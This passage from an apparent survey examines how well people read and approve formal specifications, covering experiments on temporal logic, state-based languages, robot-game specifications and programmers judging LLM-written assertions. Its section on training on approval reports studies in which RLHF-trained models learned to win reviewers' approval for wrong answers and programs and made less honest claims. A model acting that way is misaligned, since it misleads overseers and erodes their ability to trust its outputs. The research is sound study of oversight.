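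Czepa's group at the University of Vienna compared patterns with LTL and with the event processing language (EPL), which programmers use to monitor streams of events. An EPL specification has a starting verdict and a list of events that change it. For the self-test rule, the verdict would start as "satisfied" and change to "permanently violated" if the heater came on before any test.

The group studied reading first. *On the Understandability of Temporal Properties Formalized in Linear Temporal Logic* (Czepa and Zdun, 2020) reports two experiments with 216 participants in total, each of whom worked with only one of the three notations. Participants understood patterns best, EPL next and LTL least. The differences were statistically significant, and the second experiment reproduced them.

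In the 2019 study, 215 students wrote specifications instead. They received training material a week beforehand and could use their notes. They had up to 90 minutes to formalise five sets of rules about bank loans, stomach surgery and renovation work in buildings with lead paint. Three experts graded the answers independently, which took about half a year alongside their other work. The table gives the average mark for meaning, excluding eight students whose data were unusable.

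| Average mark for meaning | LTL | EPL | Patterns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bachelor's students (145) | 28% | 38% | 50% |
| Master's students (62) | 31% | 50% | 47% |
| Students from either group with at least a year in industry (59) | 31% | 44% | 49% |

Most of these differences are large. Researchers often measure the size of an effect by dividing the difference between two averages by the typical spread of individual scores, and they usually call a result of 0.8 large. Calculated this way from the published figures, the advantage of patterns over LTL is about 1.4 for the bachelor's students and 1.1 for the master's students, and EPL's advantage over LTL is about 0.7 and 1.4 respectively. Even with patterns, students earned on average only about half of the available marks.

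Among the bachelor's students, 37% of those using patterns and 35% of those using LTL agreed that their answers were correct, although the LTL answers earned far lower marks. If reviewers judge their own understanding as poorly as these students did, an organisation can't rely on them to ask for help when a notation is too hard.

Both studies come from one research group. Since 2024, no outside group appears to have replicated them, and no one appears to have repeated the Z experiments.

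### Tables, diagrams and code

Engineers who design aircraft and other control systems often use state-based languages instead. A specification in one of these languages lists the modes a system can be in and the conditions that move it from one to another. In *Investigating the Readability of State-Based Formal Requirements Specification Languages*, Zimmerman, Lundqvist and Leveson (2002) studied which features make these languages readable. They tested six computer scientists and six aerospace engineers, all graduate students, on equivalent versions of specifications taken from real aerospace systems.

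One part of the experiment used an indicator that chooses an aircraft's speed mode during the climb. Participants saw its conditions as English text, logical formulas, a diagram of logic gates and a table. Each row of the table was a condition, and each column was a combination of conditions that would trigger the mode. The questions covered finding a line, explaining it, predicting the system's behaviour and changing the specification.

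The computer scientists finished in about three hours and the engineers in almost four, with similar accuracy, although Zimmerman and colleagues had expected the engineers to benefit from knowing the aircraft systems. The researchers attribute the computer scientists' speed to familiarity with state machines, the underlying mathematical model. However, they report that previous experience with state machines made no significant difference to the results, and with six people in each group, the gap in speed may have another cause. They present the work as a preliminary exploration.

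Their experience specifying TCAS II, a system that prevents mid-air collisions, may be more informative than their laboratory work. The language they used let one part of the model trigger changes elsewhere by broadcasting an internal event. These events caused most of the errors found in the specification, and reviewers could not interpret them consistently. The designers left them out of their next language. Where one construct causes much of the trouble, as with the Electrum keyword `after`, removing it may help more than training every reader.

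Diagrams can make reading faster. In *Experimental Comparison of the Comprehensibility of a UML-based Formal Specification*, Razali, Snook and colleagues (2007) gave 41 students both a textual formal specification and one that combined formal text with UML, the standard diagrams of software engineering. The students worked faster with the combined version and stayed accurate after only a few hours of training. But diagrams don't always help, and one kind may be no better than another. In *Comparing Comprehensibility of Modelling Languages for Specifying Behavioural Requirements* (2015), 22 students read requirements as sequence diagrams, which show messages between components, and as timed automata, which show states and clocks. The researchers found no significant difference, though an experiment this small could easily miss a moderate one.

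Code is another useful comparison, because organisations already trust people to review it. In *Experimental comparison of the comprehensibility of a Z specification*, Snook and Harrison (2004) compared a Z specification with its Java implementation. They dispute the common belief that only highly trained mathematicians can read formal notations. Even if a specification is as readable as code, that is a modest standard for a safety approval, because programmers can also test code, and a specification has no such independent check.

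### What a clearer notation cannot settle

A reader can find a pattern easy to read and still miss a dangerous choice in it. Each pattern has a main requirement and a scope, which is the part of the trace where the requirement applies. Suppose technicians sometimes open a hatch on the pressure vessel, and the heater must stay off while the hatch is open. Two of Dwyer's scopes seem to fit.

| Pattern | LTL formula |
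|---|---|
| Between `hatch_opened` and `hatch_closed`, `heater_on` never occurs | `G((hatch_opened and not hatch_closed and F hatch_closed) → ((not heater_on) U hatch_closed))` |
| After `hatch_opened` until `hatch_closed`, `heater_on` never occurs | `G((hatch_opened and not hatch_closed) → ((not heater_on) W hatch_closed))` |

The two rules sound almost identical in English, but the "between" pattern applies only if the hatch eventually closes, a condition expressed by `F hatch_closed` in its formula. If the hatch jams open permanently, the "between" rule allows the heater to come on beside the technician, while the other rule forbids it. A reader fluent in LTL could spot this condition in the formula, but the pattern's wording doesn't mention it. A plain-English explanation by an AI system could easily leave it out too.

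Other faults are equally visible in every notation. In the speed-mode specification that Zimmerman and colleagues used, the aircraft must switch to the default mode when the engine-out mode engages, but it must be in economy mode if the crew has requested economy during the climb. The printed conditions don't determine which mode applies when both happen at once. This conflict appears in the English, the formulas, the gates and the tables, but none of the 18 questions covered it, so a participant could have answered them all correctly without noticing it.

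This may be why Siu and colleagues found no significant difference in accuracy between formulas, indented English text and decision trees when they asked people whether a specification was safe.

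## Experiments on judging whether a specification keeps a system safe

Researchers at MIT Lincoln Laboratory, a US defence research centre, have run two experiments on how well people can judge whether a specification keeps a system safe.

Siu and colleagues started from a common claim in robotics, that formal specifications are "interpretable", meaning that people can tell how a system will behave by reading them. They searched for papers from 2012 to 2022 that linked temporal logic with being interpretable, explainable or transparent, and found 38, of which 25 were on topic. Three of the 25 cited relevant social science, but none used it to design its method. None of the 25 tested whether anyone other than its authors could interpret the specifications.

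Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025), in *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, extended the audit to the whole field of explainable AI, which tries to make the decisions of AI systems understandable. They found studies with people in only 128 of 18,254 papers, or 0.7%. Suh had expected 30% or 40%, according to an article from MIT Lincoln Laboratory. The true figure is probably somewhat higher, because the search missed studies not mentioned in a paper's title or abstract. But Suh and colleagues point out that even a tenfold error would raise it only to 7%. Many of the studies they found were weak and only asked people whether they thought the method was explainable.

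### Capture the flag

For the 2023 experiment, Siu and colleagues asked 62 adults to judge specifications for a game of capture-the-flag on a grid. The blue team had to reach a flag and bring it home. In some cases it also had to avoid red players, which never moved. Each case showed a starting position and an STL specification that restricted where the blue players could go and when. Participants chose one of three answers:

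- The specification is valid, because every plan that satisfies it wins the game for blue.
- It is invalid because no plan can satisfy it.
- It is invalid because some plan that satisfies it lets blue lose.

A specification that no plan can satisfy is too strict, and one that allows a loss is too loose.

Participants learned the rules of the game and the STL notation, and practised with feedback. Each then judged 30 cases drawn at random from a set of 60 and rated their confidence in every answer. They saw some specifications as raw formulas, some as indented English text and some as decision trees. The specifications were short, with 17 to 49 symbols. Participants earned $5 plus 67 cents for each correct answer, with a $25 bonus for the highest score.

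Most participants came from a pool of volunteers from the general public, and the researchers also emailed formal methods groups to recruit experts. Some people thought that everyday arithmetic counted as formal logic, so the researchers lowered a person's self-rated expertise when their explanation didn't support it. After these corrections, 13 of the 62 participants counted as familiar with formal methods.

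On average, participants answered 13.6 of the 30 cases correctly, or 45%, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. Neither the format nor the complexity of the specification significantly affected accuracy, although participants preferred the English text and tended to make slightly more errors on complex specifications. People who knew more about formal methods tended to score higher, but the correlation was only 0.28, so familiarity accounts for about 8% of the variation in people's rankings.

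### Compared with always answering "valid"

Participants' score of 45% was clearly better than the 33% they would have averaged by picking at random from the three possible answers.

The participants did no better than someone who answered "valid" every time. Siu and colleagues report equal numbers of valid and invalid specifications, so a random draw of 30 cases contains 15 valid ones on average, and usually between 13 and 17. One person who always answered "valid" would therefore usually score between 43% and 57%, but the average over 62 such people would almost certainly fall within two points of 50%. Someone who answered this way without reading anything could expect to earn about a dollar more than the average participant.

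The five-point shortfall could be due to chance, because the 45% average has a standard error of about 2.6 points. Reading the specifications gave people no measurable advantage in overall accuracy over a reviewer who approves everything, but the experiment doesn't show that they do worse.

### Affirmation bias

Participants gave more correct than incorrect answers on valid specifications (effect size 0.82), but more incorrect than correct answers on invalid ones, which allowed blue to lose (effect size −1.12). Both effects are large by the usual standard. Siu and colleagues describe this pattern as an affirmation bias.

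The effect sizes put an upper limit on how often participants judged invalid specifications correctly, though they are not detection rates. If participants were right about more than half of the valid specifications and 45% of all specifications, they must have been right about fewer than 41% of the invalid ones.

Suppose participants approved 60% of the valid specifications. They would then have answered about 69% of the invalid cases incorrectly. If every one of those incorrect answers was an approval, participants approved invalid specifications at a higher rate than valid ones, and the ratio of the two rates, which measures the value of an approval, was about 1.16. An approval would then have made a specification slightly less trustworthy. The true ratio is probably lower, because the scoring also counted a rejection as incorrect if it gave the wrong reason. Someone who rejected a loose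 specification because they believed no plan could satisfy it got no credit, but in a real organisation that rejection would still have given protection.

Siu and colleagues suggest that people may look for one winning plan and stop when they find it. Consider this made-up rule for a robot that starts at home and must fetch a flag:

`F[0,30] at_flag and F[0,30] at_home`

The robot is already at home at time 0, so it satisfies the second half of the rule before it moves. It can then walk to the flag, stay there, and lose without breaking the rule. The formula `F[0,15](at_flag and F[0,15] at_home)` prevents this by requiring the robot to be at home after it reaches the flag. A reader may miss the flaw in the original rule because it is natural to imagine the robot going to the flag and coming back, which also satisfies the rule.

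A more diligent reader might search for a losing plan, fail to find one and conclude that none exists. This also produces too many approvals, but the reader needs help with the search rather than a reason to look beyond the first winning plan. The 2023 results do not distinguish between readers who stop at the first winning plan and those who search for a losing one and fail.

To see whether the bias appears elsewhere, Siu and colleagues reanalysed the trace questions from *Little Tricky Logic*. They separated the traces that satisfied the formula from those that violated it, and compared the numbers of correct and incorrect answers for each group. Correct answers significantly outnumbered incorrect ones in every case except the violating traces in the round where students thought aloud. The 2021 class also seemed to find violating traces harder than satisfying ones.

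This is weak evidence of a general bias. Only 11 students thought aloud, so a real lead for correct answers could easily fail to reach significance. Specific misconceptions could also explain the pattern. For example, most of these students showed the weak U misconception, which leads people to accept traces that violate the formula. A survey with more questions about exclusive U, which leads people to reject traces that satisfy the formula, might have shown the opposite pattern. Still, programmers judging AI-written assertions show an asymmetry similar to the one in the capture-the-flag result.

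Participants' confidence was a poor guide to whether their answers were correct. Those unfamiliar with formal methods were only very slightly more confident when they were right (an effect size of 0.12). Those who knew formal methods were highly confident whether they were right or wrong, with no significant difference between the two. They also chose each of the three answers about as often as the other participants did, although a group of 13 is too small to establish this firmly. If an organisation asked its experts to flag the approvals they were unsure of, they might therefore flag few, and not necessarily the mistaken ones.

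### Making people show their work

If people approve specifications too readily because they imagine only successful plans, making them write plans down might help. *STL: Still Tricky Logic* (Hurley, Paleja and colleagues, 2024) tested this using active learning, a teaching method in which students do something with the material instead of only reading it.

In their version of the game, a robot had to reach a goal within 30 steps without coming within one square of any red player. The red players again stood still. Each participant judged ten specifications and could answer only "valid" or "invalid". The specifications used words such as ALWAYS and EVENTUALLY instead of symbols.

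A control group gave its answers without drawing anything. The other two groups first had to draw paths for the robot that the specification allowed. They needed three winning paths to answer "valid" and one losing path to answer "invalid". For one of these groups, software checked every path against the specification and rejected any that broke it. People in that group could give up on a question after three failed attempts in a row, but the question then counted as wrong.

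The study had 55 participants. Hurley and colleagues separately analysed the four participants who explained their thinking aloud and excluded eight who had stopped making an effort, leaving 43.

| Group | People | Average accuracy | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 13 | 62% | 20 minutes |
| Drew paths without feedback | 15 | 66% | 36 minutes |
| Drew paths with feedback | 15 | 67% | 40 minutes |

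Overall accuracy was 65%, with a standard deviation of 15 points. Drawing paths roughly doubled the time people spent but made no significant difference to their scores, though the groups were too small to rule out a useful benefit. Based on the published averages and spreads, the effect of drawing paths with feedback could plausibly be anywhere from a loss of 6 points to a gain of 16. The 65% also somewhat overstates how well people did, because it leaves out the eight who gave up. Organisations also have reviewers who give up on understanding a specification, and their approvals look the same as other reviewers' approvals.

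It is tempting to read the rise from 45% to 65% as progress, but the two experiments set different tests.

| | 2023 experiment | 2024 experiment |
|---|---|---|
| People in the main analysis | 62 | 43 |
| Specifications judged by each | 30 | 10 |
| Symbols per specification | 17 to 49 | 43 to 97 |
| Possible answers | 3 | 2 |
| Average accuracy | 45% | 65% |
| Expected score from random answers | 33% | 50% |
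| Expected score from always answering "valid" | about 50% | unknown |

Participants beat random guessing by 12 percentage points in 2023 and by 15 in 2024. Comparing them with a reviewer who approves everything is more useful, but this is not possible for 2024 because Hurley and colleagues do not state how many of the ten specifications were valid. If six or seven were, that reviewer would have scored about as well as the participants.

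The 2024 experiment also did not reproduce the affirmation bias. Whether a specification was valid had no significant effect on whether people judged it correctly. One possible reason is that approving had become more work than rejecting, because it took three paths and rejecting took one, but that cannot explain the control group's answers. The analysis also used only about 430 judgements, compared with 1,860 in 2023, so it was more likely to miss a difference. The bias is therefore less certain than the large effects in the first experiment suggest.

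In the group without feedback, 34% of the paths people drew broke the specification, even though the instructions required them to draw only paths that it allowed. When a specification was invalid, people who wrongly approved it were more likely to have drawn allowed paths than people who correctly rejected it. Many of those who approved it understood the rules well enough to follow them but did not find an allowed path that loses. Some of those who rejected it were right for a bad reason, because the specification already forbade the losing path they had drawn.

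Feedback should have made that kind of lucky rejection impossible. It should also have prevented false alarms, because rejecting a specification required drawing a path that satisfies it and still loses, and no such path exists for a valid specification. Apart from eight questions on which people gave up, all of this group's errors should therefore be approvals of specifications that allow a loss. The group got about a third of its answers wrong, so if half of the specifications were invalid, it must have missed more than half of the invalid ones. This inference is tentative because it assumes that the software made sure the path behind an "invalid" answer really lost. It also fits poorly with the finding that validity made no significant difference, unless most of the specifications were invalid.

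Hurley and colleagues suspect that drawing paths may focus people's attention on a few possibilities when they need to consider all of them. People may mistake three winning paths for evidence that no losing path exists. One participant took a better approach and imagined that the robot was "suicidal" and trying to get tagged. If the robot couldn't get tagged even then, the participant only had to check whether it could fail to reach the goal in time.

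Software could do part of this search. Hurley and colleagues propose using STL's robustness margin to generate varied paths that only just satisfy the specification, and showing those to the reviewer, but they did not test the idea. A dangerous path also need not have a narrow margin. In the flag example above, the robot satisfies the second half of the rule comfortably by starting in the middle of its home area.

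### Beginners playing a game

An organisation that relied on formal specifications would presumably hire reviewers who understand them, but most of these participants were beginners. The 2023 experiment had 13 people who knew formal methods. The 2024 experiment had seven and found no significant effect of familiarity. These groups are too small to show how well a good specialist would do.

Specialist knowledge is also not quite the same as practice at this task. Siu told MIT News (2023) that even people who work on formal methods are not really trained to check specifications in this way. They often use specifications to build or analyse systems, and may seldom search one for loopholes by hand. Both papers suggest that people who look for loopholes for a living, such as auditors and lawyers, might do better. Neither experiment tested such people, or anyone who had practised for more than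 one session.

One study suggests that beginners can do well with temporal logic when the task is narrower. In *Interactive Explanations for Reinforcement-Learning Agents* (2025), people with no training in logic used an interface called ASQ-IT to describe an agent's behaviour with queries in LTLf, the finite-trace version of LTL. They could identify the relevant queries and understand the output, although some struggled with the interface's syntax for constraints. Approving a specification is a different task, because the person has to think of the behaviours that matter instead of starting with one to ask about.

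Checking a specification in the game was easier than in a real review. The opponents never moved, everyone agreed on what counted as winning, and each specification was at most about a paragraph long, which Siu described to MIT News as "much shorter than anything you'd encounter in any real system". Hurley and colleagues note that a real intention, such as watching out for nearby cyclists, is much harder to define than winning the game. If people struggle to check a specification against a clear goal, they are unlikely to do better with a vague one.

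The 2024 specifications gave every location as grid coordinates, which made the task harder than it had to be. Hurley and colleagues chose this deliberately, because with variables for distance, a specification could simply require the robot to reach the goal eventually and always stay more than two squares from any hostile player. Almost anyone could approve that correctly if they trusted the definition of distance. In coordinates, the same requirement becomes a list of areas the robot must enter or avoid, which the reader has to compare with the map. How well people judge a specification may therefore depend heavily on which variables the world model provides. Neither experiment measured this, because neither compared the same rule written both ways.

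The stakes were also low. A missed fault cost a participant 67 cents in 2023 and $2 in 2024, the same as a false alarm, so participants had no financial reason to be more careful about approving than rejecting. An engineer whose approval could lead to an injury might search for much longer. However, the people who drew paths spent about twice as long as the control group and did not clearly do better, so extra time alone may not be enough.

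Real reviewers would also have expectations about how often specifications are wrong. Participants did not know that half of the 2023 cases were invalid. Someone who has approved fifty good specifications in a row will probably expect the next one to be good, and will usually be right. Siu and colleagues do not settle how these expectations would interact with affirmation bias.

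## Experiments on judging specifications written by AI

Under the proposals for AI with proven guarantees, AI systems would write most of the specifications that people approve. The most direct test of how well people judge these specifications is *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions* (Kaufman, Murali and colleagues, 2026), in which 86 Python programmers judged postconditions that language models had written for short functions. A postcondition is a condition that must hold when a function finishes. Programmers can write one as an assertion, a line of code that raises an error if the condition is false.

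### A correct and a wrong assertion for each function

Kaufman and colleagues used 26 functions from HumanEval, a set of small problems that OpenAI developed to test code-writing models. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had written assertions for these functions in an earlier study. For each function, the researchers picked one correct assertion and one wrong one. They left out any that were trivial, very long or wrong only in their syntax, so the remaining errors were fairly plausible.

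Participants saw a function, its description in English, one assertion and usually a comment explaining the assertion. They judged whether the assertion was right, assuming the function's code was correct. They also rated how completely the assertion captured the function's behaviour and how confident they were. Each participant received ten cases, because people in a pilot lost attention after that. The researchers excluded answers given in under 20 seconds and all answers from participants who failed an attention check, which left 719 judgements. Two-thirds of the participants were professional developers.

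This task is closer to re-approval than the capture-the-flag task was, because participants compared the assertion with a statement of the intended behaviour.

In this experiment, an assertion counts as correct if it never raises an error when the function has done its job, which Lahiri calls soundness. A wrong assertion is therefore too strict. The detection rate here is for this kind of error, which is less dangerous than the overly loose specifications that people had trouble with in capture-the-flag.

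### Quick approvals and steady confidence

Participants correctly judged 73.9% of the correct assertions but only 49.0% of the wrong ones. The difference was statistically significant, and the odds of a right answer were nearly three times as high when the assertion was correct.

The ratio that measures the value of an approval was 0.69 (51.0% divided by 73.9%), so these reviews were a little better than a rubber stamp. If one assertion in ten is wrong, an approval lowers the chance of an error from 10% to about 7%. A rejection raises it only to about 17%, so roughly five in six rejected assertions would be correct. An organisation with so many false alarms might soon stop taking rejections seriously.

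Kaufman and colleagues set out to study the comments. They noticed during their early analysis the gap between correct and wrong assertions, so they had not registered a hypothesis about it in advance.

Participants' average confidence was between 3.98 and 4.14 out of 5, whether the assertion was correct or wrong and whether or not they judged it correctly. The time they took was slightly more informative.

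| Average time | Judged rightly | Judged wrongly |
|---|---|---|
| Correct assertion | 103 seconds | 108 seconds |
| Wrong assertion | 123 seconds | 97 seconds |

People approved wrong assertions faster than they rejected them. But a manager could not use speed to pick out the bad approvals, because a mistaken approval took only six seconds less than a sound one. Making reviewers wait might not help either, because participants may have spent some of the extra time on successful rejections working out an example to confirm an error they already suspected.

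Hiring experienced people may not solve the problem either. Kaufman and colleagues found no evidence that programming experience, skill in Python, practice at writing assertions or use of language models predicted accuracy. In the Z experiments, by contrast, novices did much worse than people who called themselves proficient. Everyone in the Python study could already read the language, so the study may have had no real beginners.

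### Why almost everyone missed one error

The largest gap was on a function called `common`, which takes two lists and returns the elements they share, sorted and without duplicates. With shorter variable names, the two assertions were:

- Correct: `all(x in a and x in b for x in result) and result == sorted(set(result))`
- Wrong: `result == sorted([x for x in a if x in b and result.count(x) == 1])`

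The first assertion requires the result to be sorted, have no duplicates, and contain only elements that are in both lists. The second assertion goes through the first list, keeps each element that is also in the second list and occurs exactly once in the result, sorts the kept elements, and compares them with the result.

If the lists are [1, 1, 2] and [1, 4], the function correctly returns [1]. The wrong assertion goes through the first list and keeps both 1s, because 1 is in the second list and occurs once in the result. It then compares [1] with [1, 1] and raises an error.

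The condition `result.count(x) == 1` counts occurrences of `x` in the result instead of the first list, although it looks as though it removes duplicates. The error appears only when the first list repeats an element that both lists share. The wrong assertion passes both worked examples in the function's description. One example contains a repeated number, but the repeat is in the second list, where it doesn't trigger the error.

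Of the participants who saw the correct version, 92% recognised it as correct, but only 10% of those who saw the wrong version caught the error. These percentages would match 12 of 13 people and 1 of 10, so neither is a precise estimate.

Both the correct and the wrong version allow a function that always returns an empty list, which is the same gap as in Lahiri's two-array example. Participants who called the correct version correct were right by the experiment's definition, but a reviewer who approved it as a full specification would have let a useless function through.

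The completeness ratings could have shown whether people notice such gaps. For the correct assertions, Kaufman and colleagues compared the ratings with an independent measure of how many deliberately inserted bugs each assertion detects, and found a correlation of 0.18. They conclude that developers have an intuitive understanding of completeness, but the measure accounts for only about 3% of the variation in how people ranked the assertions. This is discouraging for safety, where the main concern is specifications that are too loose.

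### Deference or difficulty

Kaufman and colleagues offer two explanations for the gap in accuracy. Developers may defer to AI-written specifications, as people in earlier research did when they accepted incorrect code suggestions. Or it may be harder to find an error in a logical statement than to confirm that the statement is right. The experiment can't separate these explanations, because nobody saw the same assertions presented as a person's work.

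If reviewers miss errors because they defer to AI, an organisation could hide who wrote a specification or train its reviewers to be more suspicious. If the errors are simply hard to see, suspicious reviewers would mostly raise more false alarms, and reviewers would need better tools instead.

The results for individual functions suggest that deference is not the whole story. The researchers published figures for the three functions with the largest gap between the two kinds of accuracy and the two with the smallest. Here they are converted to approval rates:

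| Function | Approved the correct assertion | Approved the wrong assertion | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| `common` | 92% | 90% | 0.98 |
| `match_parens` | 18% | 18% | 0.97 |
| `has_close_elements` | 77% | 82% | 1.07 |
| `any_int` | 82% | 25% | 0.30 |
| `choose_num` | 61% | 40% | 0.65 |

On `match_parens`, most participants rejected the assertion even when it was correct, which simple deference to AI would not explain. On the first three functions, people approved the correct and the wrong assertion about equally often, so their approvals were almost no evidence of correctness. They seem to have reacted to something both versions shared, such as how natural the code looked. These three functions are extreme cases, and about a dozen people judged each assertion.

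Siu and colleagues found a similar tendency to approve in their capture-the-flag experiment, where AI authorship was not the issue. This also makes difficulty the more likely explanation, although both could contribute.

Participants did better at judging assertions that checked the type of a value or compared two numbers. They tended to do worse on assertions that contained an implication, though this result was right at the edge of statistical significance. If it holds up, many safety rules may be harder to judge, because they are implications, as the valve rule is.

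### How the programmers reasoned

To find out what people were doing, Kaufman and colleagues asked ten more programmers to think aloud while judging assertions for the five functions in the table. Each person saw three wrong assertions and two correct ones, all with accurate comments. The researchers identified five strategies:

- comparing each clause of the assertion with the function or its description
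- tracing how data would flow through the assertion
- trying an example that the assertion accepts
- trying an example that the assertion wrongly rejects
- relying on intuition

Comparing clauses works well when an error shows up as a missing or mismatched piece. The description of `any_int` requires all inputs to be integers, and participants noticed that the wrong assertion left this out. The method is much less useful for `common`. The description asks for sorted, unique, common elements, and the wrong assertion has code that seems to match each of those words. A reader could check off all three without noticing that one piece of code counts in the wrong list.

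An example that breaks the assertion would expose this error, but participants rarely started by looking for one. They used such an example in 18 of the 29 cases where they thought the assertion was wrong, and in 14 of those 18 they already suspected an error. Intuition was the least reliable strategy. Participants used it in 12 of the 50 cases and were wrong in 7 of them, out of 11 wrong answers overall.

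The ten programmers gave 11 wrong answers out of 50, far fewer than expected from the main experiment. The published counts imply that they caught 24 of the 30 wrong assertions (80%) and raised false alarms on five of the 20 correct ones. In the main experiment, the average detection rate for the same five functions was 49%.

It is unclear whether asking reviewers to explain themselves has this effect, though it would be an easy and valuable improvement if it did. The group was tiny, and the researchers chose three of the functions because their earlier results were extreme, so some improvement was likely by chance alone. The participants also knew that somebody was listening. When Greenman and colleagues asked students to think aloud about LTL, the students made about as many errors as the class that had answered on its own.

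### AI-written explanations

An AI system that writes a specification can also explain it in plain English, which might help reviewers who find the notation hard. Kaufman and colleagues tested this idea with four kinds of comment and a condition with no comment. Their examples for the correct version of `common` show how the comments differed.

| Comment | Relation to the assertion | Example |
|---|---|---|
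| Exact | Equivalent | The result is sorted, unique and contains only elements found in both lists |
| Over-specified | Stricter | Adds that each element appears exactly once in both lists |
| Under-specified | Looser | Leaves out that the elements are unique |
| Incorrect | Looser in some ways and stricter in others | Claims that the result contains every shared element, but omits sorting and uniqueness |

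The incorrect comment describes the requirement that the assertion lacks, so a reader who relied on it would think the assertion rules out a function that always returns an empty list.

Overall, comments did not significantly improve accuracy, even when they were exact, and participants took 11 to 20 seconds longer per case with them. The paper does not establish why comments did not help, but one likely reason is that a comment only restates the assertion. Participants already had the function's purpose in English and still had to compare it with what the assertion required. If the assertion was subtly wrong, the error could be just as hard to notice in an exact comment.

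Under-specified comments may have lowered accuracy. Participants who saw them were right 54% of the time, compared with 63% for those who saw no comment, but Kaufman and colleagues treat this difference as anecdotal. The difference between under-specified and exact comments was statistically significant (p = 0.037), but this is fairly weak evidence because the researchers made several comparisons without adjusting for how many they made.

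The effect on confidence is better supported. Average confidence was 4.25 out of 5 with an under-specified comment and 3.99 with none (p = 0.005). An under-specified comment leaves out a condition but is otherwise accurate. A reader who checks each part of it against the code will find no errors, and may feel that they have understood the code without having considered the missing condition. In 31 of the 50 think-aloud cases, people read the English first and then used the code to confirm what they expected, which makes such omissions easy to miss.

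AI explanations of temporal logic could fail in the same way, for instance by leaving out the hidden condition in the "between" rule for the hatch.

Researchers at Smith College and Kennesaw State University have begun to study explanations of LTL itself. Students in *Augmenting, Not Replacing* (Halili, Spoletini and Grubb, 2025) learned LTL in class and then interpreted formulas with and without descriptions from a language model. The researchers used the results to improve the prompt that produces the descriptions. A follow-up, *Structured Interactions with LLMs to Support LTL* (Kung, Punuru and colleagues, 2026), examined how students use a model's explanations while translating LTL into English.

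These studies test interpretation, and good results would not show that explanations make approval safer. A student can give a perfect answer by copying an accurate description without reading the formula, and would copy an inaccurate one just as readily. To test approval, an experiment has to include wrong or incomplete explanations, as the Python study did.

### Students writing specifications with ChatGPT

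People who draft a specification with an AI assistant also have to judge what it writes and decide which suggestions to keep. Capozucca, Yampolskyi and colleagues (2025) studied this in *Do AI assistants help students write formal specifications?* with undergraduates in Luxembourg who had spent seven weeks learning B, which resembles Z. B specifications include invariants, which are properties that must hold in every state.

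Students first wrote a specification from an English description without AI, and later wrote a second one of similar difficulty with ChatGPT. They had up to two hours for each, and two instructors marked both.

| Average mark | Without ChatGPT | With ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 (6 students) | 78% | 60% |
| 2024 (10 students) | 73% | 71% |

ChatGPT did not improve the students' marks in either year. (The paper's results contradict an abstract on the conference website, according to which ChatGPT "does help".) The drop in marks with ChatGPT was much smaller in 2024, when the free version used a newer model. Capozucca and colleagues think better AI, more skilful students or both could explain the difference.

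The study can't establish that ChatGPT made the specifications worse, because it had no control group that wrote a second specification without ChatGPT. Students also may not have tried as hard on the second exercise, since the first counted for 30% of the course mark and they received no incentive to take part in the second. The researchers also asked them to reuse as much of ChatGPT's output as possible, though correctness was supposed to come first.

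Students who attributed little of their confidence to ChatGPT produced better specifications in both years. Their caution may have helped, but it is just as plausible that stronger students needed the assistant less. There were only four such students in 2023 and five in 2024, too few to tell which explanation is right.

Invariants are the part of a B specification most like a safety rule. Only two of the six students in 2023 and three of the ten in 2024 got at least half marks for them. In 2024, some of those who fell short still reported that ChatGPT had helped. Capozucca and colleagues conclude that ChatGPT did not appear to help students find or write invariants, although it may have helped them work out which operations a system needed.

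### Training models on approval

So far, the wrong specifications have been ordinary mistakes. They could become harder to catch if developers trained models on people's approvals, because training would then reward whatever reviewers accept. Many developers already train language models similarly, using reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People rate a model's outputs, a second model learns to predict the ratings, and the developers adjust the first model so that its outputs score highly.

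*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) reports the best-known experiment on this danger. The researchers trained small models to answer questions about long stories and to write programs. People then judged outputs from before and after the training, without knowing which was which. They had three minutes to judge each answer and ten to judge each program, which they could test. After the training, the models were barely more correct, but people approved their wrong outputs much more often.

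| Wrong outputs that people approved | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Story questions, reward based on ratings of similar answers | 41% | 65% |
| Story questions, reward based on general chat preferences | 47% | 70% |
| Programming | 30% | 48% |

For programming, Wen and colleagues used a stand-in for human approval as the reward. They had noticed that people mostly wrote a few simple tests, so they rewarded any program that passed the two simplest tests for its problem. After training, the models wrote programs that were harder to read, and some wrong ones passed every test a reviewer tried. People spent slightly longer on these programs and wrote slightly more tests, but still made more mistakes.

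In the later paper *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll cast doubt on how far these results apply to ordinary training. They examined the code and found that the reward model received none of the story. The model being trained received a shortened version, which in about 86% to 88% of cases did not include enough to determine the answer. In those cases, neither model had the information needed to distinguish a true answer from a false one, so the training could reward only answers that sounded convincing.

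Chandna and colleagues reran one of the two story settings with a newer model and the full text. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas in the original study it had stayed at around 50%. They did not repeat the human judging, and they looked only briefly at the programming task, where about a third of the prompts were also cut short. They accept that training on approval can encourage models to mislead people, but think the original study greatly exaggerated the effect.

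Wen and colleagues replied that many companies cut text short during training. They said they withheld the story deliberately, to represent reviewers who do not have time to check a long document.

For ordinary chatbots, Chandna and colleagues have the better argument, since a developer would normally want the reward to depend on the facts. But the flawed setup resembles specification review, which they had little reason to consider. A reviewer who cannot work out what a formula allows is in much the same position as a reward model that was not given the story. On the `common` function, people approved the correct assertion 92% of the time and the wrong one 90% of the time. Training a model on those approvals would reward the two assertions almost equally.

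*Machine Bullshit* (2025) provides some further evidence that a model's responses can win more approval while becoming less honest. After RLHF, evaluators gave the top rating to more than 80% of a model's responses, a much larger share than before. In a test set called Marketplace, the model also made more unverified claims and used more empty rhetoric, weasel words and misleading half-truths. The study measured the language in the responses but did not test whether people caught fewer errors.

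None of these experiments trained a model on approvals of formal specifications, so the size of the effect for specifications is unknown. Wen and colleagues found that models misled people far less often when they were rewarded for true correctness instead of a proxy for approval. Developers can provide that reward for programming problems that come with thorough tests. To provide it for a new safety specification, they would first need a way to know whether the specification is right, which is what they wanted the reviewer to determine.

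## Experiments on approving examples instead of formulas

In the study of AI-written Python assertions, one pair of lists was enough to show that the assertion for `common` was wrong, but the programmers who thought aloud rarely started by looking for such an example. For many formal languages, software can find these examples automatically and show them to a person to judge.

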